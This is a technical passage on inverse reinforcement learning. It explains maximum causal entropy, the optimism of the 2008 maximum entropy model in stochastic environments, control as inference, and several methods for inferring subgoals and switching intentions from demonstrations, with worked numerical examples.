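Two years later, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the model by restricting what each choice can depend on. An expert choosing an action knows the current state and what has happened so far, but not what will happen next. The learner should therefore work with the probability of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment:

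$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}).$$

Causal entropy measures how unpredictable the expert's choices are to someone who sees events in the order the expert did. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on the entire sequence of states, including later ones. The learner maximises the causal entropy while matching the expert's average features, and it treats the transition probabilities as given. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the task as estimating an unknown process, the expert's policy, from its interactions with a known one, the environment.

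The solution comes from working backwards from the last decision. For a given set of reward weights, the learner wants a policy that maximises the expected reward plus the causal entropy. Suppose it already knows $Q(s,a)$, the best total available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then has to choose probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[\,Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big].$$

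Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$. Substituting this back gives a maximum of $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. That number, plus the reward for being in the state, is the state's value to someone deciding one step earlier. Repeating the argument for every step produces the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = r(s) + \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

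The equations are called "soft" because they use the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a smoothed version of the maximum. Replacing it with the maximum gives ordinary value iteration.

In the two-door example, an expert who wants A gets $Q = 3.5$ for going left and 1.5 for going right. These are the same exponents as under softmax choice, so after the expert goes left and reaches B, the posterior for A is again 0.88. Under this model, an expert who wants A reaches it 65% of the time, which is possible.

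With a single decision, the causal model is identical to the softmax choice of the previous section. With several decisions, its values also include a bonus for having options. A second, equally good way to continue adds $\log 2$ (about 0.69) to the value. This bonus is why the model gives the three routes in the earlier example equal probabilities.

The 2008 model has a recursion of the same shape, but with a different first equation:

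$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}.$$

Here the smoothed maximum applies to next states as well as the expert's actions, as though the expert chose both. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to an agent that can pick its next state, with the logarithm of that state's probability added to its reward. For example, an expert who goes right can pick door A, which has probability 0.3 and is worth 5. The penalty is $\log 0.3$, or about −1.2, so the door still contributes about 3.8.

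They compared the two models on a simulated game of pursuit, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Each agent had its own probability, between 0.2 and 1, of succeeding when it tried to move, and each liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. The models received these probabilities and five trajectories of 40 steps, and had to predict the agents' actions in a sixth. The causal model's predictions were consistently better than those of the 2008 form across six versions of the game. The simulated agents chose optimally for a planning horizon that varied at random. Neither model described this behavior exactly, so the causal model's advantage did not come from being tested on data it had generated.

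A theorem in the same work gives a more general reason to prefer causal entropy. Among all models that predict actions from what the expert knew at the time, the causal model has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action taken. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's true average features.

### How luck can return through the averages

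The learner estimates those averages from a limited number of demonstrations, so luck can still distort the inferred reward. Suppose an expert tries the doors ten times, going left eight times and right twice, and reaches A five times. A learner that matches the observed frequency of 50% will infer that the expert is indifferent between the doors, since someone who picked directions at random would also reach A half the time. If the expert had reached A seven times, the learner would infer that the expert never makes mistakes, and its estimate of the reward would grow without limit. If the expert had reached A eight times, no policy could match the data.

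The expert's choices were the same in all three cases. Because the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate how often those choices would reach A on average, which is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. Matching that figure gives a reward of about 3.5, whichever doors the expert reached. Ziebart and colleagues note that the constraints become achievable when both the expert's averages and the model's use the known transition probabilities. The 2008 paper also mentioned in a footnote that a learner could make better use of limited data by removing variation caused by the environment. So even with the right model of choice, a learner can mistake luck for intention if it counts the features of what happened instead of what the expert's actions made likely.

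### Control as inference

The same optimism appears when a machine plans its own actions. In control as inference, the planner infers which actions it must have taken, assuming that it has succeeded. The standard reference is Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). According to *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), the approach recasts reinforcement learning as inference over exponentiated rewards.

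The construction adds an imaginary event $O$, "everything went well", whose probability on a given trajectory is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$. If the planner starts with no preference between actions, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\tau \mid O) \propto e^{R(\tau)} \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

which is the 2008 distribution again. As a description of trajectories that went well, it is correct. Most lottery winners did buy a ticket, and the draw did go their way. But it is poor advice about whether to buy one, because assuming success changes the odds of the draw as well as the probability of having bought a ticket.

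Suppose a planner can choose between a certain reward of 3 and a gamble that pays 5 half the time and nothing otherwise. If it conditions on success, it values the gamble at $\log(0.5\,e^5 + 0.5) = 4.3$ and would take it 79% of the time. If it uses the soft Bellman equations, it values the gamble at its average payoff of 2.5 and would take it 38% of the time.

The correction uses variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the closest member of a more restricted family. In this case the family contains only distributions $p_\pi(\tau)$ that some policy $\pi$ could actually produce. The planner may adjust $\pi$, but the transition probabilities stay as they are. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the logarithms of the two distributions. When the planner writes out the divergence between $p_\pi(\tau)$ and $P(\tau \mid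 O)$, the transition probabilities cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - R(\tau)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising expected reward plus causal entropy, so the soft Bellman equations again give the solution. Variational methods usually restrict the family of distributions to make a calculation easier, which loses some accuracy. Here the purpose of the restriction is to stop the planner from assuming good luck.

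### A better derivation and an exact algorithm

The 2008 paper justified its stochastic version only with a heuristic argument, and this weakness helped motivate alternatives such as maximum causal entropy. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) gave a sounder derivation in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a reference distribution that weights each trajectory by its transition probabilities alone, so that all actions count equally. Among the distributions that match the expert's features, they then find the one closest to this reference in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This gives exactly the 2008 formula without assuming that randomness has a limited effect.

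The derivation is rigorous, but it doesn't remove the optimism. The learner only has to stay close to the transition probabilities, so the model can still depart from them wherever that helps it match the features. Requiring the model to use the true transitions turns the same divergence into the negative causal entropy, and the derivation then gives the 2010 model.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms did not compute the 2008 model correctly, and one of the model's authors confirmed this to them. Their proof uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm and its 2010 revision both predict that the expert will visit all states equally often, whatever the reward, but under the model, the expert visits rewarding states more often.

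The algorithms' results are certainly incorrect for the model. But nobody in that world can influence where they go, so a real expert would visit all states equally often. The revised algorithm computes the expert's action probabilities with the optimistic recursion and then predicts their visits with the true transition probabilities, so its second step is more realistic than the model.

Combining the two halves can instead make the expert's data impossible to match. In the two-door example, the optimistic recursion keeps the probability of going left at or below 0.7, so the predicted frequency of reaching A cannot exceed $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. If the expert reaches A 65% of the time, the algorithm will keep raising the reward for A without ever matching that frequency.

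Snoswell and colleagues wrote an algorithm that computes the model exactly, by passing sums of trajectory weights forwards from the start and backwards from the end. They compared it with the earlier algorithms on FrozenLake, a standard test problem with 16 squares and random transitions. Each algorithm learned a reward function from 50 demonstrations, and they measured how much true value a policy would lose by following the learned reward, summed over all squares. The average loss was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the revision.

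Even with more demonstrations, the exact algorithm's loss did not fall to zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to the expert's optimal policy, which reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When they removed the failed episodes, the loss fell to exactly zero. One would expect this from a model that treats bad luck as the expert's choice, although they do not discuss it in those terms. A learner could not generally remove failures this way, because it would have to know the goal already to tell which episodes failed.

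They also trained the algorithms on taxi journeys in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments, and the 2008 algorithm predicted routes far worse than a rule that always chose the shortest one. Optimism about chance cannot be the reason, because transitions there were deterministic. A more likely explanation is that the 2008 listing swaps two states, so it multiplies by the probability of moving from the later state to the earlier one. A program that followed the listing literally would go wrong on any one-way street. The original team's good results in Pittsburgh suggest that their own program did not have this error, though they also considered only a limited set of reasonable routes to save time.

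### When the 2008 model is harmless

In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible next state, so the two versions of $Q(s,a)$ are equal and the 2008 model agrees with the causal one. The models also agree if chance affects only things that don't matter to the expert, such as which of two identical lifts arrives first. Otherwise the 2008 value is higher. When the possible next states differ only slightly in value, the excess is roughly half the variance of those values, so small random differences in travel time, for example, cause little error.

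The 2008 model can still fail in nearly deterministic environments. Suppose each direction in the two-door example leads to the wrong door only 1% of the time. The 2008 model and the causal model give almost identical answers for the other 99% of attempts. But if the expert goes left and slips to B, the 2008 model gives B a probability of 0.993, while the causal model gives A 0.993. Reducing the transition noise makes this error rarer but no smaller. It may have no noticeable effect when a learner averages over thousands of demonstrations, but a learner that uses the 2008 model to interpret a single accident will infer the wrong goal.

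## Splitting one trajectory into subgoals

The models so far have mostly given the expert one goal or one reward function for a whole trajectory, but people often pursue several goals in turn. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

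### Why one reward function fits badly

If the expert's reward depends only on the current state, the best action in each state never changes. Suppose a courier walks north past a café to collect a parcel, then south past the same café to deliver it. No reward function over locations makes north clearly better at the café the first time and south clearly better the second, so the learner has to treat one of those choices as a mistake. Including the parcel in the state would avoid this, but that requires knowing in advance that the parcel matters.

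Methods that look for a single reward function have even more trouble with round trips. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Michini and How simulated an expert on a 20-by-20 grid who visited three squares in turn and then returned to the start. They gave five demonstrations to three established IRL methods of this kind, and none settled on a policy that matched the expert's actions. This is unsurprising, since an expert who earned a reward simply for being at one of the four squares would have no reason to leave the best one.

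A reward function that changed with time, or with the last stop visited, could describe the round trip, but the learner would have to search more candidates and solve a planning problem for each. Michini and How instead divide the expert's actions into groups and give each group a simple reward function, with a reward at only one state, the subgoal.

### An exact algorithm

An expert can change goals without pausing, as when a pedestrian drops a wrapper in a bin while walking past. Asif and Ziebart's algorithm in *Inferring and Learning Subgoal Sequences* infers such changes from the route by computing, for each state in a trajectory $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the probability that the expert was deliberately heading there. It assumes that the first and last states are goals and that any other subgoals are among the states in between.

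The algorithm needs the prior probability $P(g_j \mid g_i)$ that an expert who has just reached the subgoal at time $i$ will next head for the state at time $j$. It also needs the probability $P(x_{i:j} \mid g_i, g_j)$ that an expert travelling between those two subgoals would take the observed route.

The learner cannot practically list every way of dividing the trajectory and multiply these probabilities for each one, because a trajectory of 100 states has $2^{98}$ possible divisions, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Asif and Ziebart avoid listing them all by assuming that what the expert does after reaching a subgoal depends only on that subgoal, not on earlier ones. The learner can then handle the parts of the trajectory before and after a subgoal separately.

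The forward term $\alpha(t)$ adds up the probabilities of all the ways the expert could have reached the state at time $t$ as a subgoal:

$$\alpha(1) = 1, \qquad \alpha(t) = \sum_{k<t} \alpha(k)\, P(g_t \mid g_k)\, P(x_{k:t} \mid g_k, g_t).$$

The backward term $\beta(t)$ does the same for the rest of the trajectory, starting from the end:

$$\beta(T) = 1, \qquad \beta(t) = \sum_{k>t} P(g_k \mid g_t)\, P(x_{t:k} \mid g_t, g_k)\, \beta(k).$$

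Their product is the total probability of all the divisions in which the state at time $t$ is a subgoal. Dividing by $\alpha(T)$, the total for all divisions, gives the posterior:

$$P(g_t = 1 \mid x_{1:T}) = \frac{\alpha(t)\,\beta(t)}{\alpha(T)}.$$

Each term is a sum over at most $T$ others, so the running time grows with the square of the trajectory's length. For 100 states, the forward terms take 4,950 additions. Computing the route probabilities beforehand can take longer, and in general that time grows with the cube of the length.

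Suppose an expert starts at state 1, detours through state 2, and stops at state 3. From state 1, the expert's next goal is equally likely to be 2 or 3, and from state 2 it is always 3. An expert heading from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 3, takes the observed route for that leg with probability 0.6. An expert whose only goal is 3 would take the detour with probability 0.1.

The forward term for state 2 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and its backward term is 0.6. The forward term for state 3 is the sum of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, for an expert who only wanted state 3, and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, for one who wanted state 2 first. The probability that state 2 was a subgoal is therefore 0.18 / 0.23, or about 0.78.

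The detour is evidence of a subgoal only because it would otherwise be unlikely. If a gust of wind could have blown the expert through state 2, the probability of the detour for an expert heading only to state 3 might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. With the other numbers unchanged, the posterior falls to 0.18 / 0.38, or 0.47. Gusts would probably disrupt the short legs too, and if the probability of each fell to 0.5, the posterior would fall further, to 0.38.

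A learner that has recorded the expert's actions can do better. Each step belongs to exactly one stretch of the trajectory, so the transition probabilities cancel as they did for a single goal, and the learner can compare the divisions by how likely each makes the expert's actions. If the expert steered towards state 3 throughout and the wind pushed it through state 2, passing through state 2 is no evidence that the expert wanted to go there.

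### Learning the probabilities

In practice, the learner rarely knows the route probabilities or how often one subgoal follows another. Asif and Ziebart estimate them with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the subgoals and updating the probabilities. In the expectation step, the learner uses its current estimates to compute the probability that the states at times $i$ and $j$ were consecutive subgoals:

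$$Q(i,j) = \frac{\alpha(i)\, P(g_j \mid g_i)\, P(x_{i:j} \mid g_i, g_j)\, \beta(j)}{\alpha(T)}.$$

The maximisation step chooses new estimates that make the data as likely as possible, weighting each pair of states by $Q(i,j)$. The algorithm then repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The result is only a local optimum, so a different starting point can lead to different subgoals.

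With little data, this procedure can also turn a weak preference into near certainty. In the three-state case, $Q(1,2)$ is 0.78, so the maximisation step raises the prior probability of heading for state 2 from 0.5 to 0.78. If the route probabilities stay fixed, the posterior rises to 0.93 in the next round and 0.98 in the one after. If the detour has a probability of 0.4, the posterior instead falls slowly towards zero. The data in both cases are a single trajectory, and whether the posterior ends up near one or near zero depends on the assumed probability of a slip.

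### Tests on simulated and real walkers

Asif and Ziebart tested the inference step on artificial trajectories with six subgoals each. They drew each subgoal at random around the previous one, connected the subgoals with straight lines, and placed about three points per unit of distance along the lines. Then they moved each point randomly off its line, with a variance of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and generated 100 samples at each noise level. They counted a point as a subgoal if its posterior exceeded 0.5. The algorithm's accuracy fell as the noise increased, and at the highest level it sometimes mistook points for subgoals when they happened to stick out from the line.

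This test was fairly favourable because the algorithm used the same distribution that generated the points. The noise was also independent at each point, so the walker never had to steer back on course, as it would after a real slip.

Asif and Ziebart then tried to explain anomalous-looking trajectories from recordings of pedestrians in a laboratory. Earlier studies had discarded these trajectories and kept 166 others. In one example, the algorithm placed a subgoal within arm's reach of a rubbish bin, which may explain the walker's odd route. It also placed subgoals near the beginning and end of the path, which they attributed to errors in the tracking software. In another example, a walker took a roundabout route past a table, and the algorithm gave moderate probability to several subgoals along the route. These examples show that subgoals can make strange routes intelligible, but nobody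 had recorded what the pedestrians wanted, so they can't confirm that the inferred subgoals were correct.

### Grouping actions by subgoal

Michini and How's method works with recorded states and actions, and it groups the actions by subgoal without requiring each group to be one continuous stretch. The learner doesn't have to know the number of groups beforehand. Its prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables. When customer $i$ arrives, they join a table with $c$ people already at it with probability

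$$\frac{c}{i-1+\eta},$$

and start a new table with probability $\eta/(i-1+\eta)$. Here the customers are actions and the tables are subgoals. Popular tables attract more customers, so the prior favours a few large groups, and a smaller value of $\eta$ favours fewer groups. Without some such preference, the learner could explain any trajectory perfectly by giving every action its own subgoal.

If $z_i$ is the group of action $i$ and $g_j$ is the subgoal of group $j$, the joint probability of the actions, groups and subgoals, given the states, is

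$$\prod_i \pi_{g_{z_i}}(a_i \mid s_i)\; P(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})\; \prod_j P(g_j).$$

The first factor is the action likelihood under softmax choice, the second comes from the restaurant process, and the third is the prior for each subgoal.

There are far too many possible groupings to compute their posterior probabilities exactly, so the learner uses Gibbs sampling, which changes one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. It begins with all the actions in one group. In each round, it draws a new subgoal for every group, favouring states that make the group's actions likely. Then it reconsiders each action, which can stay where it is, join another group or start a new one. After many rounds, a grouping's frequency approximates its posterior probability.

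To reduce planning, Michini and How consider only states that the expert visited as possible subgoals. The learner solves one planning problem for each of these states at the start and never plans again. In their tests, this initial planning took about 15 seconds, while the older methods needed about half a second of preparation. Each later round took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 seconds for the older methods.

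All the tests used grids in which a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The method found the three subgoals of a simulated expert and all four stops of the round trip on which the single-reward methods had failed. When the expert had a single reward function, the method performed about as well as methods designed for that case. The learner saw the actions and knew the transition probabilities, so it could distinguish failed moves from the expert's choices. But the simulated experts always chose the best action, and in the subgoal tests they moved on only after reaching their current subgoal, so these tests satisfied the assumption that every subgoal is a visited state.

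### Using place and time

The restaurant process ignores the order of the actions, which makes it easy to mistake an error for a change of goal. Suppose an expert has taken 20 actions towards one subgoal and one stray action that has a probability of 0.01 under that subgoal. Suppose also that a randomly chosen subgoal would give the stray action a probability of 0.1 on average, and that $\eta$ is 1. The weights are then 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for the existing group and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for a new one, so the learner will give the stray action its own subgoal a third of the time. This probability is the same whether the other 20 actions came immediately before and after the stray one or an hour earlier.

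*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) replaces the Chinese restaurant process with a distance-dependent version. In its temporal model, each action links either to itself or to another action, usually one close in time, and actions connected by a chain of links share a subgoal. A stray action in the middle of a steady run gets its own subgoal only if it links to itself and no other action links to it. The learner therefore needs stronger evidence to infer a brief change of goal.

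Their spatial model links states instead of actions. It measures the distance between two states by the expected number of steps to go directly from one to the other, which accounts for walls and transition noise. Each state has one subgoal for the whole trajectory, so the model can predict what the expert would do in nearby unvisited states. The spatial model suits an expert with a fixed policy, while the temporal model suits the courier who passes the café in both directions.

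Šošić and colleagues also change the action likelihood. In a grid with random slips, they found that softmax choice made corners and edges look like subgoals even when the expert's path did not point towards them. A corner is easier to stay in, which raises the value of heading for it and makes the expert seem more certain about each step. They therefore rescale the action values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0, and then apply softmax choice.

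The rescaling also changes how transition noise affects the evidence. In the two-door example, left now scores 1 and right scores 0 for an expert who wants door A, even if left is only slightly better. With an inverse temperature of 2, a step to the left gives A a probability of 0.88, the same as before. If the slip probability rises from 0.3 to 0.45, the posterior stays at 0.88, whereas ordinary softmax choice would reduce it to 0.62. This is an improvement only if people choose just as carefully when their choice makes little difference.

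To test predictions, Šošić and colleagues generated random environments with 100 states and ten actions. Repeating an action in the same state led to the same place only about half the time. The simulated expert had a fixed reward function and chose the best action 90% of the time. When only a few states carried rewards, the subgoal methods needed less data to predict a good policy than methods that infer one reward function. As the number of rewarded states grew, Michini and How's method became much worse, but the spatial model remained better than all the alternatives. This shows that subgoals can be useful for describing an expert's behaviour even if the expert doesn't have subgoals.

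The temporal model's main test used eight recordings of a person guiding a robot arm through various movements by hand. The researchers divided the recordings into segments and took the end of each segment as the true subgoal. Compared with Michini and How's method, the temporal model reduced the distance between the inferred and true subgoals by more than 70% on average. The true subgoals were therefore always places the arm had reached, and both methods considered only such places. The learner also inferred each action from the direction the arm moved, so the test could not show whether it would detect a slip.

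### What people count as a subgoal

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, compared a similar model with human judgement. Their 29 participants watched workers collect items in a simulated warehouse with nine items in three rows. Each job had a destination and one or more lists of one to three items to deliver there. Workers could also pick up extra items if this didn't lengthen their route, so passing an item didn't prove it was on a list. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and had to work out how many lists there were and what was on them.

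The model uses the restaurant process to group whole paths, and each group has its own ordered list of subgoals. The researchers compared the model with three simpler rules, correlating each one's output with the proportion of participants who chose each list.

| Model or rule | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Groups paths that could share a list | 0.973 |
| Analyses each path separately | 0.644 |
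| Assumes the worker wanted every item on the path | 0.495 |
| Counts the paths that are compatible with each list | 0.267 |

In one job, every path included item 5, but always along with other items. Participants inferred that the workers wanted only item 5, since they kept going out of their way to reach it. In another job, the real lists were item 1 alone and item 3 alone, and every path was already an efficient route to the destination. Participants still found both lists, because the same items appeared too often to be a coincidence. If a worker had no preference among the three items in a row, the chance of passing one particular item on all eight trips would be 1 in 6,561.

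People therefore did not assume that workers wanted everything they reached, and they used evidence from several paths to decide what was intentional. But the workers' moves always succeeded, so they picked up things they weren't seeking only when it was convenient. The results don't show how well people recognise subgoals when an expert might have reached a place by slipping.

### Slips that look like changes of goal

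An expert may switch goals before reaching the first one. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) combines forward and backward terms to infer a changing goal at each moment. If the probability of a change is zero, later movements affect the learner's belief about every earlier goal equally. If the expert picks a new goal at random after every step, neither past nor future movements help to identify the current one.

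Suppose a drone has a northern and a southern destination, each equally likely at first, and its pilot switches between them with probability 0.1 after each step. A move towards the pilot's current destination has probability 0.6, and a move away from it has probability 0.1. The drone moves north, then south. Given these two moves, the probability that the pilot was aiming for the southern destination on the second step is 0.62. If the drone then moves north again, this probability falls to 0.31, whereas another move south would raise it to 0.86.

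A slip can look like a change of goal, but the correction that follows makes a change of goal less likely, so a learner that waits for the next few steps will make fewer of these mistakes. Even then, it will assign a 31% probability to a single gust being a change of goal, because this calculation uses only the drone's movements. If the learner had the pilot's commands, and all three were "north", using the same figures as action likelihoods would put the probability at about 1%.

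The assumed rate of switching strongly affects these results, and a fixed rate is seldom realistic. Someone who has just finished an errand is more likely to change goals than someone halfway through it. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the fixed rate with a small neural network that predicts the expert's current intention from everything observed so far. The learner infers a separate reward function for each intention, and the inference step takes time proportional to the number of intentions. Their model predicted behaviour in trajectories it was not trained on better than the alternatives they tested. They take this as a sign that animals and artificial agents switch between distinct goals, but it is only indirect evidence, since a model can also predict well by treating a recurring mistake as a separate intention.

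### Subgoals the expert never reached

Michini and How require every subgoal to be a state the expert visited, which assumes that the expert eventually reaches every subgoal they attempt. In a stochastic environment, this can rule out the expert's true goal before the learner has considered any evidence. In the two-door example, an expert who goes left and ends at door B has visited only the starting point and B. A subgoal method that considers only visited states, and treats the last one as a goal, will conclude with certainty that the expert wanted B, even though the action likelihood gave A a probability of 0.88.

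Further steps won't correct this unless the expert eventually reaches A. The error is also more common for difficult subgoals, because the expert is more likely to miss them. If an expert makes one attempt at each of three subgoals, with a 70% chance of success each time, they will reach all three in only 34% of trajectories. In the rest, the learner will leave out at least one subgoal and may put a false one where the expert ended up.

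Some methods make the same assumption in the likelihood instead of the list of candidates. Nakahashi and colleagues give a path zero probability under any list of subgoals it doesn't complete in order. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers a robot's task from one to three demonstrations by having a vision-language model write short programs that describe possible goals, subgoals and constraints. The likelihood under a program is zero for any demonstration that doesn't satisfy the program's goals. The assumption is reasonable when a teacher deliberately shows a robot a finished task, as in the paper's experiments, but it would be a mistake with Meltzoff's adult, who never got the loop onto the prong.

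A learner that helps someone during a task cannot require subgoals to be completed, because the person has not finished. Nakahashi and colleagues therefore dropped this requirement in a second experiment, in which a simulated helper watched a worker set off and then fetched an item the worker would need. After learning from a few earlier paths, the helper performed almost as well as one who knew the lists from the start. The helper knew all nine items in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise gave their algorithm a list of gems, so it could recognise a gem as the goal even after the agent had lost any chance of reaching it.

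Without such a list, the learner can allow every state in the environment to be a subgoal. Šošić and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two trajectories that approach the same place from different directions but stop before reaching it. A learner restricted to visited states needs a separate subgoal for each trajectory, while an unrestricted learner can explain both with a single subgoal at that place. Allowing unvisited states also helps when an expert heads for a distant goal, gets distracted, and then returns to the original plan.

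If any state can be a subgoal, the learner has to solve a planning problem for every state, and many states often remain plausible given the demonstrations. In one of Šošić and colleagues' grids, the expert went around the right-hand end of a wall, and their model spread its probability over a large area on the far side because a subgoal anywhere in that area would explain the route. Restricting the candidates to visited states would have given a more precise answer, but much of that precision would have come from assuming that the expert reached the subgoal.

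## Learning subgoals that recur across demonstrations

A learner with several demonstrations can compare them, so it no longer has to assume that the expert reached every subgoal on a single run. Random slips tend to happen in different places each time, while an expert who wants to visit a particular place will keep going there across runs.

Suppose a drone passes through a square well off its direct route. Before the flight, the learner gave that square a 1% chance of being a subgoal. If the square is a subgoal, the drone passes through it on 80% of flights, and if it isn't, gusts take the drone there on 5%. After one flight through the square, the probability that it is a subgoal is only 14%. After a second such flight it is 72%, and after a third it is 98%.

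This calculation assumes that gusts on different flights are independent and that the learner knows how often the drone would reach the square by chance alone. Some methods that look for repetition never estimate how often this would happen, and they can mistake a feature of the environment for a goal.

### Switching between reward functions

A driver heading to lunch may leave the highway when an electronic toll takes effect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) models such changes with a hidden variable $z_t$ that records which of several reward functions is active at step $t$. The learner receives trajectories of states and actions, the transition probabilities, and the number of reward functions. It returns the reward functions, the probability of switching between them in each state, and the most likely division of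 each trajectory into segments.

The algorithm uses expectation-maximisation. In the expectation step, it combines forward and backward terms, much as Asif and Ziebart do for a single trajectory, to compute two sets of probabilities:

$$w_t(k) = P(z_t = k \mid \tau), \qquad \xi_t(j,k) = P(z_{t-1} = j,\, z_t = k \mid \tau).$$

These are the probability that reward function $k$ was active at step $t$, and the probability that the expert went from $j$ to $k$ at that step. In the maximisation step, the algorithm chooses each reward function $r_k$ to maximise the weighted action likelihood

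$$\sum_t w_t(k)\, \log \pi_{r_k}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and re-estimates the probability of switching from $j$ to $k$ in state $s$ as

$$\Lambda_{jk}(s) = \frac{\sum_{t:\, s_t = s} \xi_t(j,k)}{\sum_{k'} \sum_{t:\, s_t = s} \xi_t(j,k')}.$$

Each sum runs over all the demonstrations. As with a single goal, the transition probabilities cancel, so a lucky or unlucky result is not itself evidence that the expert switched subgoals.

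Pooling demonstrations helps the learner distinguish a change of goal from a mistake. If 50 runs pass through a junction with the same reward function active, and only one seems to switch there, the estimated switching probability falls to 0.02. In the next round of estimation, a single odd action at that junction would have to be 49 times as likely under the other reward function as under the current one to make a switch as probable as not. If only one run visits the junction, the learner has nothing to pool there, but it can do better by learning how observable features, such as a barrier or a driver's speed, affect switching everywhere.

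Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid where a simulated expert headed for a destination and sometimes turned back at barriers. They removed every demonstration that passed through one of the barrier squares, and the learner still estimated the switching probabilities there accurately. On this grid and another, the algorithm predicted behaviour nearly as well as the expert's true model, and much better than a version that allowed only one reward function per trajectory.

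They also applied the algorithm to 59 taxi journeys in Singapore with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. It found one reward function for driving directly to the destination and another for detouring along two particular roads. Drivers on a detour tended to stay on it at low speeds and switch to the direct route at higher speeds. However, the example driver was slow because he was on an uphill slip road, so the pattern may reflect drivers' locations as much as their goals.

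### Intentions inferred from mice

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, use almost the same expectation step, but the switching probabilities do not depend on the state. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, also has a faster way to find each reward function. Under softmax choice with an inverse temperature of 1,

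$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s).$$

If a mouse turns left 88% of the time at a junction and right 12%, going left must therefore be worth about 2 more than going right. The algorithm subtracts the discounted value of the states each action may lead to, which leaves linear equations for the immediate rewards, and solves these by least squares. When the transition probabilities are unknown, another version estimates the necessary averages from the recorded transitions.

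On 1,024 simulated trajectories, the method tracked how likely it was at each step that the expert had given up. It generally outperformed an earlier method whose reward function changes smoothly over time, but at one setting the earlier method recovered the goal-seeking policy more accurately.

The animal data came from mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which supplied water. For mice with restricted access to water, the method inferred one intention to head for the water and another to return to the entrance, which Zhu and colleagues called "thirsty" and "tired". "Thirsty" was more common early in a run and "tired" later. For mice that already had enough water, the method inferred "exploring" and "tired". This difference between the groups makes the labels more credible, because the experimenters had changed the animals' motivation by restricting water.

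In another task, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. Once a mouse was choosing well, the experimenters switched which spout gave water. The method found three patterns of behaviour, in which the mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time. Zhu and colleagues interpreted these patterns as exploitation, disengagement and exploration, respectively. These labels describe strategies more than goals, since a mouse could want water throughout and still change strategy when it became unsure which spout supplied it.

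### Boundaries that demonstrations share

In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) look for subgoals at changes in movement, such as when a driver who is parallel parking pulls forward, straightens up and then reverses. Their learner takes trajectories as lists of measurements, such as position, orientation and speed, and doesn't require the number of subgoals as input. It returns an ordered set of subgoal regions and a reward function that depends on which ones the robot has reached.

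The algorithm first groups short windows of movement so that, within each group, the next measurement is roughly a linear function of the current one. It marks a boundary wherever a trajectory passes from one group to another. It then clusters the boundaries from all the demonstrations by location, and each cluster becomes a subgoal region. This is meant to keep changes that happen consistently across demonstrations. However, the published procedure sets no minimum number of demonstrations per cluster, so it doesn't explicitly prevent one driver's mistake from becoming a subgoal.

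Finally, the learner adds a memory to the state, with one entry for each subgoal, and fits a reward function by maximum entropy IRL. The memory lets the robot act differently on a second visit to the same place, like the courier with the parcel. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer history-dependent rewards directly from an expert's behaviour in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*.

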